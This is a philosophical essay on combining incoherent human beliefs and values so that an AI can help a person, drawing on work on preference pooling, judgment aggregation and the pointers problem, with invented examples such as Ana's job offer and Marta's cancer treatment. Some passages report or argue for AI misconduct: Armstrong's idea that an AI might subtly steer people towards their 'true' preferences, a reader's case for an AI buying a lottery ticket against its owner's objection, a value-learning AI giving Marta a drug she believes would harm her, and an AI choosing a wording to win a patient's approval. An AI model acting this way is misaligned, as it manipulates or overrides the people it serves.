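Like many people, Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the gamble with the larger prize in the second, which violates his own theory of expected utility. He then redescribed the options as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each choice, both options give the same prize on 89 tickets, so the choice depends only on the other 11. Savage asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, decided that he would not, and changed his second preference. He felt he had corrected an error. But as Infante and colleagues point out, he had consulted a third inclination and given it priority over the other two. Changing his first preference instead would also have made his choices consistent with his theory.

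Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, replied that we can sometimes identify a person's mistake without assuming a perfectly rational agent inside them. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that Joe values health and appearance more than the pleasure of sweets, and so would choose fruit if he were not making a mistake.

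Infante and colleagues reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) by adding some details about Joe. He also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. If we asked Joe which of these situations best represents his true self, his answer might also depend on where he was when we asked.

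This answer is convincing if Joe's regrets are evenly balanced. If he regretted the cake in almost every situation, even while hungry and looking at another slice, Hausman would have good evidence that the cake was a mistake, without needing to assume an inner agent. How much we can purify a person's preferences therefore depends partly on how stable their second thoughts are, which is an empirical question. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when people pay more than they have to for identical electricity. Hausman (2022) agrees in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that using purified preferences as a general standard conflicts with the finding that people lack a stable ranking of their options. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) also treats the critique as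 powerful and looks for new foundations for measuring welfare without paternalism.

We could also purify Joe's preferences by looking for the coherent set of attitudes closest to his own. But suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. He can become coherent by giving up either the cake or the aim of staying healthy. Each is a single change, so we can't tell which is closer by counting changes. Ana faces a similar choice between trusting her first answer and trusting her second.

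Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest practice they call regularization. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient might have only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. The doctor could fit a consistent utility function to the answers because a decision requires one, without claiming that the patient had that function in mind. An AI could do the same for Joe. The model would still include his health, his appearance and the pleasure of eating cake as things he cares about, but the AI would be responsible for some of their weights.

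### Using people's own standards of correction

Demski suggests that an AI could learn how people judge whether a change in their thinking is an improvement, and then use whichever model is better by those standards. That model could leave out variables people use now. For example, if people's standards favoured it, the AI could drop depression as a hidden condition and restate the wish to be rid of it in other terms. Demski thinks people have to decide what would count as a more accurate model of a latent variable, because the variable may not correspond to anything real.

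His example of people whose morality rests on their ancestors' ghosts is a good test because simpler methods fail on it. Suppose an agent's utility depends only on whether the ghosts are happy. Once the agent is certain there are no ghosts, honesty and lying have the same expected utility, so it has no reason to prefer either. Its beliefs and values are coherent, but few of the people in the example would want to reason this way. With full information, they would learn that the ghosts do not exist, but not whether to remain honest.

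Suppose, though, that the AI studies how they have changed their minds before. When they learned that thunder was not the ghosts' anger, they stopped making offerings during storms but kept sheltering travellers, who still needed it. They seem to accept that they should drop a practice when its only purpose is gone, but keep it if there are other good reasons for it. By this standard, they should remain honest, since they rely on each other's word, and stop leaving food on graves for the ghosts to eat. This is close to one of the reactions Demski describes, in which people try to work out what they would have valued without believing in ghosts and where that belief distorted their values.

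This standard gives an answer, but the person might also believe that nobody should lightly abandon what their ancestors taught. Both standards support honesty, but they conflict over the food on the graves. Someone who thinks first about their duty to the dead may keep leaving food as a mark of respect, while someone who thinks first about the absence of ghosts may find it pointless. Path dependence can therefore affect the standards for correction too, and Carlsmith's doubts about relying on people's present attitudes also apply to those standards.

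In the hardest version of the example, the people do not trust their own reaction to the news. Demski says they then need philosophical help to work out how to change their minds. If an AI provides this help, it has to present the arguments in some order, and that order may influence what they conclude. The AI could reduce this influence by showing them what conclusions other orders would lead to before they decide.

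## What would it take to combine a person's several models into one?

An AI could aggregate a person's sub-models by applying a fixed rule that combines them into a single model, instead of asking the person to reflect until their views fit together. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied aggregation for groups such as juries and panels of experts, but we can treat each sub-model as one member of a group. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) mentions a similar case, in which someone planning a mountain hike has to reconcile their own conflicting opinions about how safe mountaineering is.

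The rules combine opinions about the same outcomes, so the sub-models need some variables in common. The infection and witchcraft sub-models of illness may share a variable for severity, especially if severity is a natural latent, but only the witchcraft sub-model has one for who sent the curse. An AI could drop that variable, or add it to the infection sub-model and choose a probability for it. Either way, the AI would settle a question the person has left open.

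### Pooling probabilities

Suppose that when Ana rereads her friend's messages, she thinks there is a 90% chance that her friend is happy, but when she remembers their last phone call, she thinks the chance is 50%. The simplest rule for combining these estimates, linear pooling, takes a weighted average. With equal weights, the result is 70%.

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies the probabilities instead. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that add up to 1, the pooled probability of each outcome *s* is proportional to

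P₁(*s*)^*w*₁ · P₂(*s*)^*w*₂

With equal weights, this is √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67, for "happy" and √(0.1 × 0.5), or 0.22, for "unhappy". The first number is three times the second, so the pooled probability that the friend is happy is 75%.

The difference between 70% and 75% is small, but the two rules behave differently when Ana learns something or divides the outcomes more finely.

| Pooled probability that the friend is happy | Linear | Logarithmic |
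|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 75% |
| After bad news, if we pool first and then update | 21% | 25% |
| After bad news, if we update first and then pool | 30% | 25% |
| With "unhappy" divided into "lonely" and "ill" | 70% | 83% |

The bad news Ana hears is that the friend has cancelled a holiday, which we can suppose is nine times as likely if the friend is unhappy. This lowers her 90% to 50% and her 50% to 10%. With linear pooling, the result depends on whether we combine her opinions before or after she hears the news. The order doesn't matter with logarithmic pooling, because the news multiplies the odds in both sub-models by the same factor, and so multiplies the pooled odds by that factor too.

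For the last row, suppose the messages suggest a 9% chance that the friend is lonely and a 1% chance that they are ill, while the phone call suggests 5% and 45%. Ana's chance of happiness in each sub-model is unchanged. Linear pooling still gives 70%, but logarithmic pooling now gives a higher chance of happiness than before, because it gives less weight to outcomes on which the sub-models differ greatly, such as illness.

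No reasonable rule is unaffected both by how finely we divide the outcomes and by whether we pool before or after updating on new evidence. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that preserves any opinion all members share and bases the pooled probability of each claim only on the members' probabilities for that claim. A rule unaffected by how finely we divide the outcomes would have to meet the second condition. But linear pooling gives the same answer whether we pool before or after updating only if one member has all the weight, in which case it doesn't combine the members' opinions.

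Both rules also assume that the members' probabilities are based on the same evidence. If the messages and the phone call are separate evidence, and Ana would have said 50% without either, then she has learned nothing from the call and should stay at 90%. If each had led her to 90% separately, she should be almost 99% confident. For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend a third rule, multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities without taking a root and corrects for the members' starting probabilities. To use it on one person, an AI would have to identify which memories each sub-model draws on.

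Giving each sub-model more weight on the topics where it is most reliable can make the combined model incoherent. Suppose someone feels unwell and considers three possible causes. At the clinic they give flu 60%, food poisoning 30% and stress 10%, and at home they give 20%, 20% and 60%. If we trust the clinic sub-model about flu and food poisoning and the home sub-model about stress, the probabilities add up to 150%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% would change the probabilities we trusted.

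Averaging can also create connections that are in none of the sub-models. Suppose Ana has two sub-models, and her friend's work and health are independent in both. Each has a 90% chance of going well in the first sub-model and a 10% chance in the second. Averaging gives each a 50% chance, but it gives a 41% chance that both go well, rather than the 25% that independence would imply. An AI using this average would treat news about the friend's work as evidence about their health. Logarithmic pooling avoids the problem in this example, though not in every case.

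### Majority votes on linked claims

If the sub-models contain only yes-or-no judgements, we could let the majority decide each one, but the combined model may be inconsistent. Suppose David Lewis had three fragments, each containing two of his three beliefs about Princeton and rejecting the third. Each belief would win by two votes to one, so the combined model would contain all three, even though they can't all be true.

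| | Street runs east to west | Railway runs north to south | The two are parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fragment B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fragment C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each fragment is consistent, but a majority of fragments supports each of the three beliefs, though not always the same majority, and the three cannot all be true. Voting would therefore restore the contradiction that Lewis wanted to remove.

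The same thing can happen with any two claims and their conjunction. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They consider groups that judge at least two separate claims, the conjunction of those claims, and its negation. No rule can always give such a group a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes everything on the list that follows from them, if the rule must also meet three conditions:

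- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on each claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

Stronger theorems soon superseded this one, according to Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*.

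List and Pettit discuss escaping the result by giving up one of the conditions. A group can give up anonymity by letting one member decide. This may be unfair to people, but sub-models have no right to equal treatment. If Lewis had formed fragment A by looking at a map and the others by guessing, he could use fragment A.

A group can also give up systematicity by voting on some claims first and deducing the rest. But if Lewis does this with his beliefs and starts with the directions of the street and the railway, he will conclude that the two are not parallel. If he starts with the direction of the street and the claim that the two are parallel, he will conclude that the railway does not run north to south. The result depends on which claims he treats as premises, much as Giovanni's moral views depended on the order in which he considered them.

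The theorem is less of an obstacle for a person's beliefs than it seems, because we can use probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If we count each yes as 100% and each no as 0%, linear pooling gives each of Lewis's three beliefs a probability of two-thirds, and these probabilities are coherent together. The contradiction returns only if he has to accept every claim that is more likely than not.

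### Beliefs and values together

Combining beliefs and values at the same time is harder. Suppose Ana has a job offer. At work she enjoys challenges and expects the new job to be demanding. At home she wants an easier life and expects the new job to be easy. If staying in her present job has a value of 0, her two sub-models and their average might look like this:

| | At work | At home | Average |
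|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the job is demanding | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Value if it is demanding | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Value if it is easy | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Expected value of taking the job | +0.6 | +0.6 | −1 |

Ana wants the job both when she is at work and when she is at home, but the averaged model ranks declining it above taking it. This violates the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if every member does.

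Other ways of combining beliefs and values have the same problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and whose values depend only on its members' values. They prove that if the rule for combining beliefs preserves unanimous opinions and the whole procedure satisfies the Pareto principle, the group must always adopt the beliefs of one particular member.

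The economist Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) for groups whose members all satisfy Savage's axioms. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, only dictatorial rules satisfy a weak Pareto principle. With a stronger principle, which also lets one member's preference decide when the others are indifferent, not even a dictatorial rule works.

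An AI could preserve Ana's agreement with herself by averaging the last row, +0.6 and +0.6, instead of averaging her beliefs and values separately. But then it couldn't use better information. If it found out that the job was demanding, it would need Ana's value for a demanding job, and her two values for that average −1.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that the Pareto principle is the mistake. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks he has at least a five-in-six chance of winning, and they cannot both be right. They agree to fight only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite wishes. Mongin (2016), in a paper written in 1997, called this "spurious unanimity". Gilboa and colleagues argue only that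 the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that someone should stop it.

They therefore apply a form of the Pareto principle only to options on whose outcome probabilities all members agree. This restriction removes the impossibility. They prove that the group's beliefs must then be a linear combination of its members' beliefs, and its values a linear combination of its members' values.

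Ana's agreement with herself is spurious in the same way. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a test in which agreement counts only if a single belief would justify everyone's preference. Ana's values at work justify taking the job only if the chance that it is demanding is at least 75%, while her values at home justify it only if that chance is at most 25%. No belief meets both requirements, so the averaged model can reasonably reject the job.

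With linear pooling of beliefs, the result can still depend on whether we average before or after updating on new evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates this with a version of the duel in which one man might have a better weapon. The averaged model at first opposes the duel. When both men learn that the weapons are equal, updating the averaged probabilities should change the verdict, but averaging the men's updated probabilities leaves it the same. Dietrich proves that, given at least three possible states of the world, a very weak Pareto principle and a continuity condition, a group can follow Bayes' rule consistently only by averaging values linearly and pooling beliefs logarithmically. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 50% for Ana's job, so she would get the same advice. But with logarithmic pooling, an AI also has to choose how finely to divide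 the outcomes.

Another possibility is to give up the single probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a result by Danan and colleagues, who require a group to respect agreement only when its members have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. The group can then keep a set of probability distributions, each a mixture of its members' beliefs. For Ana's friend, this could mean keeping every probability of happiness from 50% to 90%. This represents the disagreement more accurately, but an AI would need a further rule for choosing when the distributions favour different options.

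### Counting only choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call *x* unambiguously better than *y* for a person if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the other options and however the choice is presented. This criterion doesn't require combining the person's beliefs and values, or a theory of why people choose as they do.

This kind of ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose *a* were better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*. Offered all three, the person would have to choose one, but they never choose any of them when the option ranked above it is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion ranks more pairs without sometimes calling a person's choice an error. If a person has consistent preferences within each frame, and every set of options can appear in every frame, their criterion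 ranks one option above another exactly when the person prefers it in every frame.

The criterion leaves many pairs of options unranked. It doesn't rank cake and fruit for Joe, who picks whichever is at the front of the counter, or the two programmes in the disease problem for someone whose choice depends on the wording. It does better with anchors. If the most someone would offer for a bottle of wine varies between $10 and $25 depending on the first number they consider, the criterion still implies that they should buy the wine at $5 and refuse it at $40. It gives no answer for prices between $10 and $25, and that range would be narrower if the anchor had less effect.

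We also have to decide what counts as a frame. If the position of the cake were part of the option, "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" would be different foods, and Joe would never have contradicted himself. As with relabelling Ana's answers, this removes the conflict by making his choices useless as a guide to anything else. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car is still red if someone else picks it, so its colour is part of the option, but "chosen by Joe this evening" would no longer be true, so the time of choosing is part of the frame.

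Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude some choices, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated. But suppose someone wants the salad when planning dinner and the burger when it arrives. Some will say the earlier choice is wiser because it is free from temptation, and others will say the later one is because the pleasure is real by then. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts cannot settle this from the choices alone.

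Ana's job offer shows a more serious weakness. She would accept it both at work and at home, so if those are the only two frames, the criterion ranks taking the job above staying. A rule that never overrules choice also accepts spurious unanimity. To avoid this, we would have to exclude choices that rest on false beliefs, which requires knowing what Ana believed.

### Building values from small pieces

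Stuart Armstrong has proposed a procedure that starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect within a person's own mental model. Examples include wanting to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. An AI would find these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that don't push the person into an unusual state of mind, and would estimate how strong each preference is.

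The AI would then group similar preferences, extend them to situations the person has never considered, put them on a common scale and add them up. A person's preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of their other preferences. Preferences about very unusual situations would count for less, because people's concepts may not work there.

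Armstrong and Mindermann proved earlier that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. Armstrong's procedure avoids this problem by using what happens inside the person's head and assuming that certain mental comparisons are the person's preferences. He acknowledges that this assumption is a choice, and he prefers to say that the AI constructs a person's values rather than learns them.

The procedure separates values from mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI would record the wishes for happiness and respect, and advise against the relationship if it would bring neither. For Ana, it would record that she prefers a demanding job when she is at work and an easy one when she is at home, and use its own forecast of what the job is like.

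Extending preferences to new situations is much harder than adding them up. One critic of the proposal gave the example of caring about happy conscious experiences. To apply that preference to every possible physical system, an AI would have to know which systems are conscious, which people have not worked out. Armstrong agreed that current machine learning methods could not do this. He accepts that the procedure could take many forms, but hopes that each would avoid disasters, because strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, would outweigh any strange result from the smaller ones.

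### Who sets the weights?

An AI can set the weights for beliefs by checking which sub-model has made better predictions, but it can't check values this way. The AI could give more weight to the values Ana acts on more often, but that would favour work simply because she spends more time there. It could ask Ana, but her answer may depend on whether it asks at work or at home.

Extreme weights can reverse the advice. With linear pooling and the same weights for beliefs and values, the combined model recommends the job only if one of Ana's sub-models has about 90% of the weight.

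Even equal weighting requires a common scale. If we multiplied all of Ana's values at work by ten, she would make the same choices there, but the average value of a demanding job would rise from −1 to +3.5. Dietrich sets each member's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. This may be fair between people, but within one person it could give a passing mood as much influence as a lifelong commitment. Armstrong would instead use the strength of each preference, which requires some way of comparing strengths across sub-models.

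There may also be no correct scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions do not account for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. If Ana's wishes for a challenge and for rest are incommensurable, any weights would create a trade-off she has never made.

Ana might not accept the result either, because under the averaged model she should refuse a job that she wants both at work and at home. But if the AI first persuades her, with good evidence, that the job is equally likely to be demanding or easy, her expected value for taking it becomes −1 in both sub-models, and she will turn it down without any averaging of her values. If the evidence shows instead that the job is certain to be demanding, she will want it at work but not at home. The AI needs weights for her values only in this second case, and she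 has more reason to accept weights that she helped to choose.

Armstrong expects people to resist being told what their true preferences are, and has suggested that an AI confident in its result might subtly steer them towards it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. Steering her would also mean that Ana's eventual agreement was no longer evidence that the AI had combined her values well.

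## Does an AI need a single model of the person in order to help?

Each way of combining Ana's sub-models is meant to produce one set of beliefs and values for an AI to act on, but the AI may not need one to help her. A good doctor can help a patient without a complete account of what the patient values, and some writers on alignment want AI systems to help people in a similar way. Others accept that people are incoherent but think the hardest problems would remain even if people were coherent.

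We can compare these views using an invented patient, Marta, who has cancer and can have either surgery or radiotherapy.

| Share of patients alive | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | 90% | 100% |
| After one year | 75% | 85% |
| After five years | 45% | 30% |

Marta chooses surgery when she reads these figures. If she instead reads how many patients have died by each date, she is alarmed that 10% die within a month of surgery, and she chooses radiotherapy. She has a few weeks to decide, and an AI system is helping to manage her care.

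### Marta as several coherent agents

When Wentworth first described the pointers problem, Steiner objected that real people don't have a unique set of values or a unique model of the world. Wentworth replied that people's preferences are probably incomplete, but that this doesn't change the problem. We can represent incomplete preferences as a set of agents, each of which ranks all the options, and say the person prefers one option to another only if every agent does.

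Marta could be two such agents. One ranks surgery first, radiotherapy second and no treatment last, while the other swaps surgery and radiotherapy. Both prefer either treatment to none, so Marta does too, but she has no overall ranking of surgery and radiotherapy. Each agent cares about latent variables, such as how well Marta's children will cope. An AI would have to work out what those variables correspond to even if Marta were only one of the two agents.

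Wentworth's reply is sound within its limits, but his solution to the pointers problem may be least developed for the variables that matter most here. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for usually illustrating natural latents with things like gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely with friendship, loyalty or beauty. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

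The set of agents works less well if Marta's beliefs also conflict. Suppose she thinks her chance of dying within a month of surgery is 30% after reading about deaths, but 5% after reading about survival. Each agent can have its own probabilities and still be coherent. But agreement between agents with different beliefs can be spurious, as it was with Ana's job offer, and the set of agents would represent it as a firm preference.

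No set of coherent agents can represent a mistake that someone makes within a single sub-model, such as the conjunction fallacy about Linda, because none of the agents would make it. To reproduce the mistake, we would have to add a readout that distorts what the agents believe.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), a post about Wentworth and Lorell's research, defends using Bayesian agents as an approximation. It accepts that people are not optimal reasoners and that nobody will find tables of probabilities in a brain. But it argues that minds need compact models of what causes what to predict and control their surroundings well, so a Bayesian description should fit better the more pressure a mind has been under to succeed. This argument is most convincing for tasks with quick feedback, such as judging where a ball will land. It is less convincing for decisions such as choosing between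 cancer treatments, which few people make often enough to learn from their mistakes.

### Could one of Marta's answers be a mistake?

Wentworth has since treated the existence of human values as an empirical question. In *What Is the Alignment Problem* (2025), he imagines a farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. The wish makes sense because hens do form an order, at least roughly. If hens often pecked in cycles, with A pecking B, B pecking C and C pecking A, no hen could be third, though the wish would still make sense if there were only a few such cycles.

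Wentworth also thinks we can talk about a person's values only if human minds have a certain structure. His best guess is that the brain receives rewards and explains them by assigning values to things in the world, much as it explains what it sees by assuming hidden causes. If so, people's opinions about their own values are estimates, which can be wrong. In the comments on his post, he says that most apparent inconsistency comes from wrong estimates. He predicts that people more often find they never really wanted something than that they wanted it and then stopped. He thinks researchers could test this in principle, although people rarely track the difference.

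On this view, Marta may well prefer one of the treatments already, in which case one of her two answers is a mistake. She is unlikely to find out which in hindsight, because dying a month after surgery wouldn't tell her what she had wanted, and recovering wouldn't tell her what radiotherapy would have been like. A critic in the same discussion points out that the same option can appeal to someone or put them off depending on how they think about it, even when they are only deciding what to eat. It is then unclear what an AI aligned with their values should do.

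If the farmer's hens have no pecking order, he can ask himself why he wanted the new one to be third and look for another way to achieve that. The AI could likewise ask Marta why she wants each treatment. If her main aim is to be at her daughter's wedding in three months, radiotherapy probably gives her the better chance, however anyone words the figures. If she mainly wants to see her young son grow up, surgery probably does. This approach works if her reasons are steadier than her choices and don't conflict with each other.

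### Many models of one person

Steiner's objection goes beyond incomplete preferences. It concerns the models an observer uses to describe people more than the sub-models people use themselves. An observer could describe Marta as wanting a long life but panicking at the word "die", as dreading an early death but taking false comfort from the word "survive", or as having no settled preference. Steiner compares such descriptions of a person's values to fractions that approximate pi, where 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is the "true" one.

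Wentworth answered with the example of a robot whose builder wrote a utility function into it. An observer who studies the robot's circuits may attribute different goals to it than one who studies its software, but "the utility function the builder wrote" still refers to one thing. The example shows that several descriptions can coexist with a single set of values, but not that people like Marta have such a set, since nobody wrote a utility function into them.

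*A Case for AI Alignment Being Difficult* raises another objection, that if people don't really have values, they don't really value alignment either, so they can't be seriously trying to achieve it. But Steiner denies only that any one description of a person's values is uniquely correct. He accepts that many descriptions are reasonable and that they often agree. Marta wants to recover under every reasonable description of her values, which is enough to distinguish an AI that helps her from one that lets her die.

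In *Goodhart*, which concludes a series of posts on the subject, Steiner argues that an AI should learn to do without "True Values" and aim for the range of values that reasonable models attribute to a person. The danger is that the AI will look for options on which the models disagree wildly. He imagines ten models of someone's taste in food, nine of which rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10 while the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so an AI that averaged the ratings would choose this meal over one that all ten models rated at 9. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models and avoid situations in which the models disagree this much. He thinks the whole idea of a person's preferences breaks down in those situations, and doesn't think they hide some wonderful future.

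A reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. Marta has a similar problem. The models disagree about both treatments and agree only that doing nothing is worse, so the AI can't avoid the disagreement by choosing something else.

The AI could still be cautious and judge each treatment by the lowest score any model gives it. Suppose one model scores surgery at 8 and radiotherapy at 5, while another scores them at 2 and 6. The lowest scores are 2 for surgery and 5 for radiotherapy, so the AI recommends radiotherapy. If we add 4 to both of the second model's scores, radiotherapy is still 4 points ahead in that model, but the lowest scores become 6 for surgery and 5 for radiotherapy, so the AI recommends surgery. This method therefore needs a common scale, as averaging does.

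Steiner's proposal thus needs many models of Marta instead of one, and some way to compare them. He wants the AI to learn how she would like it to model her and to resolve conflicts between the models. He accepts that this is circular, because the AI needs some model of her to learn what she would like. One of the problems he lists as unsolved is how to compare preferences between models with different variables.

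### Policies the person expects to be good

Demski proposed in *Policy Alignment* (2018) that an AI should do what the person would expect to have good results. He originally called the idea "policy approval". To define it, he starts with a perfectly rational person who has probabilities P_H and utilities *u*_H. An AI with evidence *e* should choose the action *a* that makes the following sum, taken over all states of the world *s*, as large as possible:

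Σ P_H(*s* | the AI does *a* when it has evidence *e*) · *u*_H(*s*)

Both the probabilities and the utilities are the person's. In value learning, the more familiar approach, the AI combines the person's utilities with its own probabilities.

The two approaches differ when the AI and the person disagree about the facts. Suppose the AI is confident that an experimental drug would cure Marta, but she is confident that it would harm her. A value-learning AI would give her the drug if it could, while Demski's AI would do so only if she trusted its medical forecasts more than her own opinion.

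One reader argued that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner would object. Demski replied that an owner who thought the AI reliable about lotteries would approve of such purchases in general, and that an owner with good reason to distrust it should not want it to act on its own confidence. That answer is reasonable, but people who distrust a reliable AI for bad reasons would still miss the prize, as Marta might miss the cure.

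Demski's proposal has a clear advantage when several models fit a person equally well. An assistant deciding whether to pack Ana's umbrella needs to know only her expected discomfort without it. This was the same in both accounts of her behaviour, so the assistant doesn't have to separate what she believes from what she wants.

Incoherence is harder to avoid. Demski concedes that people's probabilities are probably incoherent, so the AI still has to decide which parts of them are irrational and which are real. If it applied the formula to Marta's choice of treatment, it would get surgery or radiotherapy depending on the wording. The formula would also endorse Ana's job, which she expects to be good whether she is at work or at home.

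The proposal looks better if people judge the AI's general way of acting and not each result, because a person's views about a procedure can be consistent even when their views about the outcome aren't. Whichever version of the figures she has read, Marta might approve of an AI that shows her both and gives her a few days to think. Ana might approve of one that finds out what the job is like before accepting it for her.

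However, we can describe a procedure in more than one way. Marta may like an AI that "respects your decision" but dislike the same AI if told that it "leaves you to decide alone". Demski points out that an AI's full policy may be too large and too strange for a human to understand, so the human would need a compact description. Someone, or the AI itself, would have to choose the wording.

### Standards for a role

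Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that it is unclear what alignment with a person's preferences means when those preferences conflict across contexts. They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A system with a narrow task would follow standards specific to that task, while a general assistant would have to meet the ideal of a good assistant.

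Doctors and patients might agree on three rules for a system that advises patients: give both the survival and the death figures, explain that surgery is riskier at first but better in the long run, and never choose a wording to get a particular answer. Writing or following these rules doesn't require knowing how Marta ranks the treatments. Unlike the other proposals, the rules also address the danger that an AI able to predict her response to each wording could use its predictions to make the decision for her.

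But an assistant's role alone doesn't determine how to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves observe that we have to estimate a person's goals to judge whether an action helps them. An assistant that gave every patient the same balanced leaflet would need no model of Marta, but it could not tell her which figures bear on the wedding or on her son.

The same paper describes a partial model that might be enough. It divides a decision into three stages: people evaluate the options separately by each thing they value, weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and then choose. Marta may be consistent in the first stage, since she always agrees that surgery is better for long-term survival and radiotherapy is safer in the coming months. The wording may affect only how she weighs the two. In that case, an AI could rely on its model of the first stage and leave the weighing to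 her.

If the AI had to go further, the paper suggests that it assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. If Marta settled on surgery after a week with both sets of figures, that choice would count for more than either of her first reactions. This is reasonable, though it may favour whichever version she read first. It also assumes that thinking brings her closer to what she wants, and Carlsmith's argument about path dependence gives some reason to doubt that.

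The standards might also leave open the hardest question, which is whether the AI may recommend a treatment if Marta has seen everything and still can't decide. The role has to specify this, but people's views could depend on whether someone describes it as guiding patients or pressuring them.

### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

An AI can respond to a conflict between someone's sub-models without resolving it, as long as it notices the conflict, which is comparatively easy. If the AI can predict that Marta will choose surgery after one wording and radiotherapy after the other, it can conclude that her first answer is not a safe basis for action, even without knowing why she switches. A program like Centaur, which predicts choices without separating beliefs from values, could in principle be good enough to notice such conflicts.

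The AI could then ask her. One reader of Demski's work suggested a compromise in which an AI acts on the person's utilities and its own beliefs, but asks for clarification whenever the result is too far from what the person would approve of. That would catch the disagreement about the experimental drug. To catch framing effects, the AI would also have to check whether her approval changes when the same choice is described differently.

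Asking takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to help. Suppose the wrong treatment would cost Marta 6 on some scale, and the AI thinks either treatment is equally likely to be the wrong one. If it acts now, the expected cost is 3. If it spends a week discussing the choice with her, the delay costs 1, and there is a probability *q* that the discussion reveals the right treatment. The expected cost is then

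1 + 3(1 − *q*)

This is less than 3 if *q* is more than one third. To do the calculation, the AI needs to know roughly how much each mistake would matter to Marta and how likely she is to reach a stable view.

The calculation also assumes there is already a right treatment for the discussion to reveal. If Marta's preferences are incomplete, the discussion may create a preference instead. The AI could still have good reason to ask, because she may want to decide for herself, but her answer would not prove that she had wanted that treatment all along.

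While Marta is deciding, the AI can try to keep both treatments available. *What Is the Alignment Problem* describes an idea that Wentworth developed with Lorell, that a good solution to one part of a larger problem avoids side effects that would interfere with the other parts, however those turn out. For Marta, the AI could arrange the scans that both treatments require and avoid any drug that would rule out either one.

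This takes some knowledge of Marta, though less than choosing for her would. Almost every action closes off some possibilities, and which of them matter depends on the person. A singer may refuse a drug with a small risk of permanent voice damage that most patients would accept. Waiting can also close off possibilities, because the cancer may spread.

Whether deferring to a person is safe depends on how the AI gets their approval. The same post discusses a conjecture by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the strategies people would approve of fall into two well-separated groups, those that do what people want and those that fool them. If so, an AI could aim for the first group even before anyone has a full account of human values. Framing may blur the boundary between the groups. An AI that shows Marta only the survival figures tells her nothing false and gets her sincere approval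 for surgery, but with a different framing it could have got her equally sincere approval for radiotherapy.

We could try to avoid the problem by building systems that don't model people at all. Demski thinks researchers have neglected this approach, as he writes in *The Pointers Problem*. A program that predicts survival from scans could be very useful to Marta without representing anything about her mind. Somebody would still have to present its predictions to her, though, and decide what to do if she changed her mind each time they were presented differently. She could help by saying early on who should choose if she is still undecided when time runs out. The AI would then need to be right about one fairly simple wish, which it could check by asking her about it in several ways.
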